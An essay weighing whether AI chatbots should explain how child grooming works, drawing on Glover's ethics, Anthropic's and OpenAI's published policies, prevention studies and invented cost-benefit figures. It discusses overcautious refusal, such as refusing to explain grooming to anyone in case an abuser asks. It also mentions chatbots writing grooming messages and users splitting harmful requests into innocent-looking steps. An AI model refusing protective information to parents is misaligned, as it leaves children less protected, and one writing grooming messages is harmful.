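Anyone who argues that an answer does no harm because the information is easy to find should also accept that it does little good. If a would-be offender can easily find a charity's page, so can a mother. Availability therefore reduces the answer's benefit as well as its harm, and if it reduces both by the same share, the balance between them doesn't change.

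A better defence of answering is that offenders probably search harder than parents do. A man who is planning abuse has a strong reason to keep searching, while a mother with a vague worry about a coach may take a refusal as a sign that she is being silly and stop looking. If nine in ten would-be offenders but only half of parents would find the information elsewhere, refusing to answer keeps it from a tenth of the offenders and half of the parents. Nobody has measured either share, though, and a hesitant man might give up as easily as the mother.

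### Glover on making no difference

In 1975 the British philosopher Jonathan Glover published "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", an essay about people who use that claim to excuse an act. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover notes that a hired killer could make the same argument.

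Glover nonetheless takes the excuse seriously. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for an ethics course, explains that he thinks only consequences make an act right or wrong, so an act that truly changes nothing is not wrong. He complains that people claim to be changing nothing when they are changing something.

People sometimes treat a tiny harm as no harm. Glover imagines 100 hungry bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit tells himself that he has hurt nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person must count his fraction of it, even if nobody could detect that fraction alone.

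A company whose chatbot answers millions of questions is in the position of all the bandits together. If each answer about grooming added, on average, a one-in-a-million chance of another child being abused, ten million answers would lead to the abuse of about ten more children. The company couldn't excuse itself by saying that no single answer mattered. It would also have to count tiny benefits in the same way, and a one-in-a-million chance of protecting a child is just as easy to overlook.

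A charity that adds a page to fifty similar ones may add no harm, because a would-be offender who would have read one of the others gains nothing from the new page. But the same is true of each charity's page, even though together the pages supply everything the offender could have read instead. The fair comparison for the charities as a group is therefore a world in which they all stop publishing this guidance. Few of the men in the Queensland survey had ever used the internet, so taking down every page would probably prevent little abuse, and parents would lose the guidance.

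Glover also thinks people forget the side effects of what they do. If the scientist refuses the job on principle, he may make such work a little less respectable among his colleagues. Some side effects reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. The excuse that something is already available can work the same way. If one company lets its chatbot write grooming messages because a rival's already does, the next company has an even better excuse, and messages that were once hard to get become easier to find.

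### Help that is wrong even if someone else would give it

Many people would say that writing such a message is wrong whatever anyone else does. Glover calls this kind of view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that a brave man can let the lie come into the world, but not through him.

Glover doubts the principle and explains why with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A traveller arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. They offer to free the other nineteen if he shoots one himself. Williams thought it was not obvious that the traveller should accept. Glover replies that a man who refuses in order to avoid doing wrong himself may be putting his own innocence ahead of nineteen lives.

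That objection doesn't apply to refusing to write a message for a man who wants to abuse a child. Refusing harms nobody. The child is no worse off if the man gets the message elsewhere, and he may not get it at all. So even someone who agrees with Glover about the traveller has no reason to write it.

Refusing to explain grooming to anyone, in case an abuser is listening, is much more like the traveller's refusal. The person who refuses can be sure that no abuser learned anything from them, but a child may be abused because the refusal left their mother unable to recognise the signs.

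### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their users and models

*Claude's Constitution* describes how Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to behave, and the company uses it in training. It gives this question as its example of "dual-use" content, meaning information that people can use to protect others or to harm them. It says a question about the tactics of people who prey on children could come from a worried parent or from someone malicious. Anthropic tells Claude to weigh the benefits and harms in context rather than prescribing an answer.

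The constitution lists several factors to consider when weighing a possible harm. They include how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it would affect, whether Claude would cause it directly or only help a person who does, and how much Claude's help adds, which is little when the information is freely available. For a general explanation of grooming, availability and the low chance of harm favour answering, while the severity of child abuse counts against it. The four-step argument is therefore incomplete, because it relies on availability alone. Anthropic also says that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe.

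Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message. Claude can't tell them apart, so its reply acts as a policy for all of them. Anthropic's example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe, the information is easy to find, and it gives the few with bad intentions little help, so Claude should probably say which chemicals to keep apart and why.

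Anthropic treats a request for detailed instructions for making the gas as a different case. It says that providing them without hesitation would not fit Claude's character, even if the user could find them elsewhere. This is close to the Solzhenitsyn principle, and it shows that Anthropic doesn't regard availability as a complete excuse. Anthropic also says that some tasks are too dangerous to help with even if only one user in a million would misuse them, and that others are fine even if most users mean harm, because the harm they could do is so small.

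The exercise tells Claude what to think about but supplies no figures. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 1,000 people asking about grooming would be parents, or how much an offender would gain. The constitution also describes what the company intends, and its preface admits that Claude may not always behave that way. (Tests such as CAREBench exist partly for this reason.)

OpenAI's published rules ban using its services for the "grooming of minors," and also ban abuse images and sexual role-play involving children. The rules apply to ordinary users and to outside developers who build products on its models.

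A ban on a use clearly covers the worst cases. A man who has a chatbot write messages to win a child's secret trust is breaking the rule, whether or not he could have written them himself. But the rule concerns what he is doing, which the company often can't see, so it doesn't settle how a chatbot should answer a question that a mother and an abuser would ask in identical words. OpenAI's rule and Anthropic's weighing are compatible, and a company needs something like both.

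### Does educating parents protect children?

This weighing assumes that explanations do some good. The most impressive evidence comes from Pennsylvania, which ran a prevention programme in five counties from 2018 to 2020. It combined a media campaign and training for the general public, a lesson for children aged about seven or eight, and training for parents already involved with the child welfare system.

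In *Rates of Population-Level Child Sexual Abuse After a Community-Wide Preventive Intervention*, Noll, Felt and colleagues (2025) used data from similar counties without the programme to estimate how many reports of child sexual abuse the five counties would have had without it. Within a year, reports were significantly below that estimate. *3 ways to reduce child sexual abuse rates*, an article from the lead author's university, the University of Rochester, puts the fall at 17 per cent for substantiated reports and 34 per cent for unsubstantiated ones, and says that 110 fewer children were abused.

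This result is important because only a year earlier, an American expert panel had concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether programmes to prevent child abuse work. But it is imprecise. For substantiated reports, the plausible range runs from about a quarter of the central estimate to twice the central estimate. The counties were also not assigned at random.

The Pennsylvania study counted reports of abuse, not abuse itself. *Child abuse prevention education policies increase reports of child sexual abuse* examined American state laws between 2005 and 2019 and found the increase described in its title. If the Pennsylvania programme also made people readier to report, abuse must have fallen by more than reports did. But the training could instead have made adults more selective about what they reported, in which case some of the fall in reports would not reflect a fall in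 abuse.

The study is weak evidence about parents. The state had planned to train about 300 parents and 72,000 members of the public, but it reached 135 and 14,660, according to Scimex's *Education programs could reduce the rate of child sexual abuse*. If 110 fewer children were abused, 135 parents can't have been responsible for much of that. About 17,000 children had the lesson, and a University of Rochester fact sheet, *The First Ever Program to Produce Population-Level Reductions in Child Sexual Abuse* (2025), calls the school part "especially effective". But the figure it gives in support, 92 per cent of classrooms taking part, measures participation. Harp points out in a commentary on the study that the parts ran at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

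Studies that looked only at parents show what parents learned and did, but not what happened to children. *Parental Involvement in Programs to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* reviewed 24 of these studies, including seven randomised trials. Of the 16 studies that measured what parents did, 14 found an improvement, mostly in talking to their children about abuse. Parents' knowledge improved in only 10 of the 18 studies that measured it. Perhaps parents already partly knew what they should do and mainly needed encouragement to do it.

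In one of the better trials, 110 parents had home visits. Those whose visits included material on sexual abuse reported more protective behaviour than the others, and still did a month later. Pennsylvania used the same parent training.

But five of the 14 improvements in behaviour were not tested statistically, parents usually reported their own behaviour, and no study followed them for more than two months. Only 17 per cent of the parents whose sex was known were fathers. None of the 24 studies showed that fewer children were abused. The review also found no sign that the programmes did harm, though it warns that teaching children about abuse could make them anxious or wary of ordinary touch, effects that hardly anyone has measured.

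*Adapting a selective parent-focused child sexual abuse prevention curriculum* (Guastaferro, Abuchaibe and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence for programmes open to all parents as mixed and their participation as low. A mother who asks a chatbot about her son's coach is already looking for information, and she has a particular man in mind. She may be more likely to act on what she reads than someone who attended a workshop, but this is a guess, since none of these studies tested it.

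### A thousand people ask how grooming works

Because so little has been measured, invented figures are the best way to see what the decision depends on. Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI system how grooming works. Ten are would-be offenders and 600 are protective adults. The other 390 are students, novelists and curious people for whom the answer makes no difference to any child they know.

Suppose the explanation raises each would-be offender's chance of abusing a child by 0.1 percentage points, and that a man who does so abuses one child. The expected number of extra victims is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. For each protective adult, suppose the explanation lowers the chance that a child in their care is abused by 0.01 percentage points, a tenth as much. The expected number of children protected is 600 × 0.0001 = 0.06. (Both figures are differences from what these people would have found without the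 AI system.)

If 100,000 people asked, in the same proportions, explaining would lead to the abuse of one more child and prevent the abuse of six others. Explaining is clearly better than refusing on these numbers, but one more child would still be abused, and the fact that the information was available elsewhere would not lessen that harm.

The break-even point comes where the two sides are equal:

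would-be offenders × uplift = protective adults × protective gain

With ten would-be offenders, 600 protective adults and the same protective gain, explaining would do as much harm as good if the uplift reached 0.6 percentage points, six times the figure above. If the uplift stayed at 0.1 points, the 1,000 askers would have to include 60 would-be offenders for the harm to equal the good.

A small average uplift can come entirely from one person. If nine of the ten men learn nothing and the explanation raises the chance for the tenth, a beginner, by six points, the total uplift still reaches break-even.

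Some people think causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one. If they consider abuse caused by the explanation more than six times as bad as abuse it would have prevented, they should refuse to answer even on these favourable figures. Glover would count the two equally, which seems right for a policy that covers thousands of people, because whoever sets it is choosing which children to put at risk either way.

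The protective gain in the example is deliberately small, at one child for every 10,000 protective adults. In Pennsylvania, if the university's figure is right, there was one fewer abused child for about every 290 people the programme taught directly. Most of those people were children in a classroom, and the media campaign reached many others, so we can't use this figure to estimate the effect of giving a parent an explanation. But it suggests that one in 10,000 is not wildly optimistic.

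The example leaves out some harms, such as a mother suspecting an innocent coach, and some benefits, such as a survivor finally understanding what happened to her. Its result also depends heavily on what people ask for and what they reveal about themselves.

| Invented case, 1,000 askers | Would-be offenders | Uplift for each | Expected extra victims | Expected children protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
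| General explanation | 10 | 0.1 points | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Message to win a child's secret trust | 10 | 2 points | 0.2 | 0 |
| General explanation for people who say they want to abuse a child | 900 | 0.1 points | 0.9 | 0 |

The second case assumes the same askers as before, but the answer changes because they would get a ready-made message instead of an explanation. The message helps a would-be offender more and gives a parent nothing she needs to protect her child. In reality, the mix of askers would also be worse, since few parents would ask for such a message. Adding innocent askers would not justify granting the request, because the protective gain is zero for each of them, whether there are 600 or 600,000.

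In the third case, the explanation is identical to the one the mother received, and it helps each would-be offender no more than before. The total harm grows because nearly everyone asking is now a would-be offender, and the benefit disappears because none of them is trying to protect a child. The other 100 might be joking or testing the system, and they lose almost nothing if it refuses.

Anthropic illustrates the same point with a request for help whittling a knife. Claude should explain how to do it, but not to a user who adds that he wants to kill his sister with the knife, and it can stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if he then says he was joking. Intent can also emerge gradually, when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. A man might ask how abusers gain trust, then what eleven-year-old girls like to talk about, and then how to word a message that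 a girl's parents won't see. The last question distinguishes him from the original 1,000 askers, and Claude shouldn't answer it just because it answered the earlier ones.

Some people who reveal a sexual interest in children want help to avoid abusing one. A man might write that he is afraid of what he could do to his niece, and ask how grooming starts so that he can stop himself. He is a would-be offender in the sense used here, because he is tempted, but an explanation could make him less likely to do harm. A flat refusal would be a bad answer, because he needs to be told not to be alone with the girl and how to reach a confidential helpline that same day.
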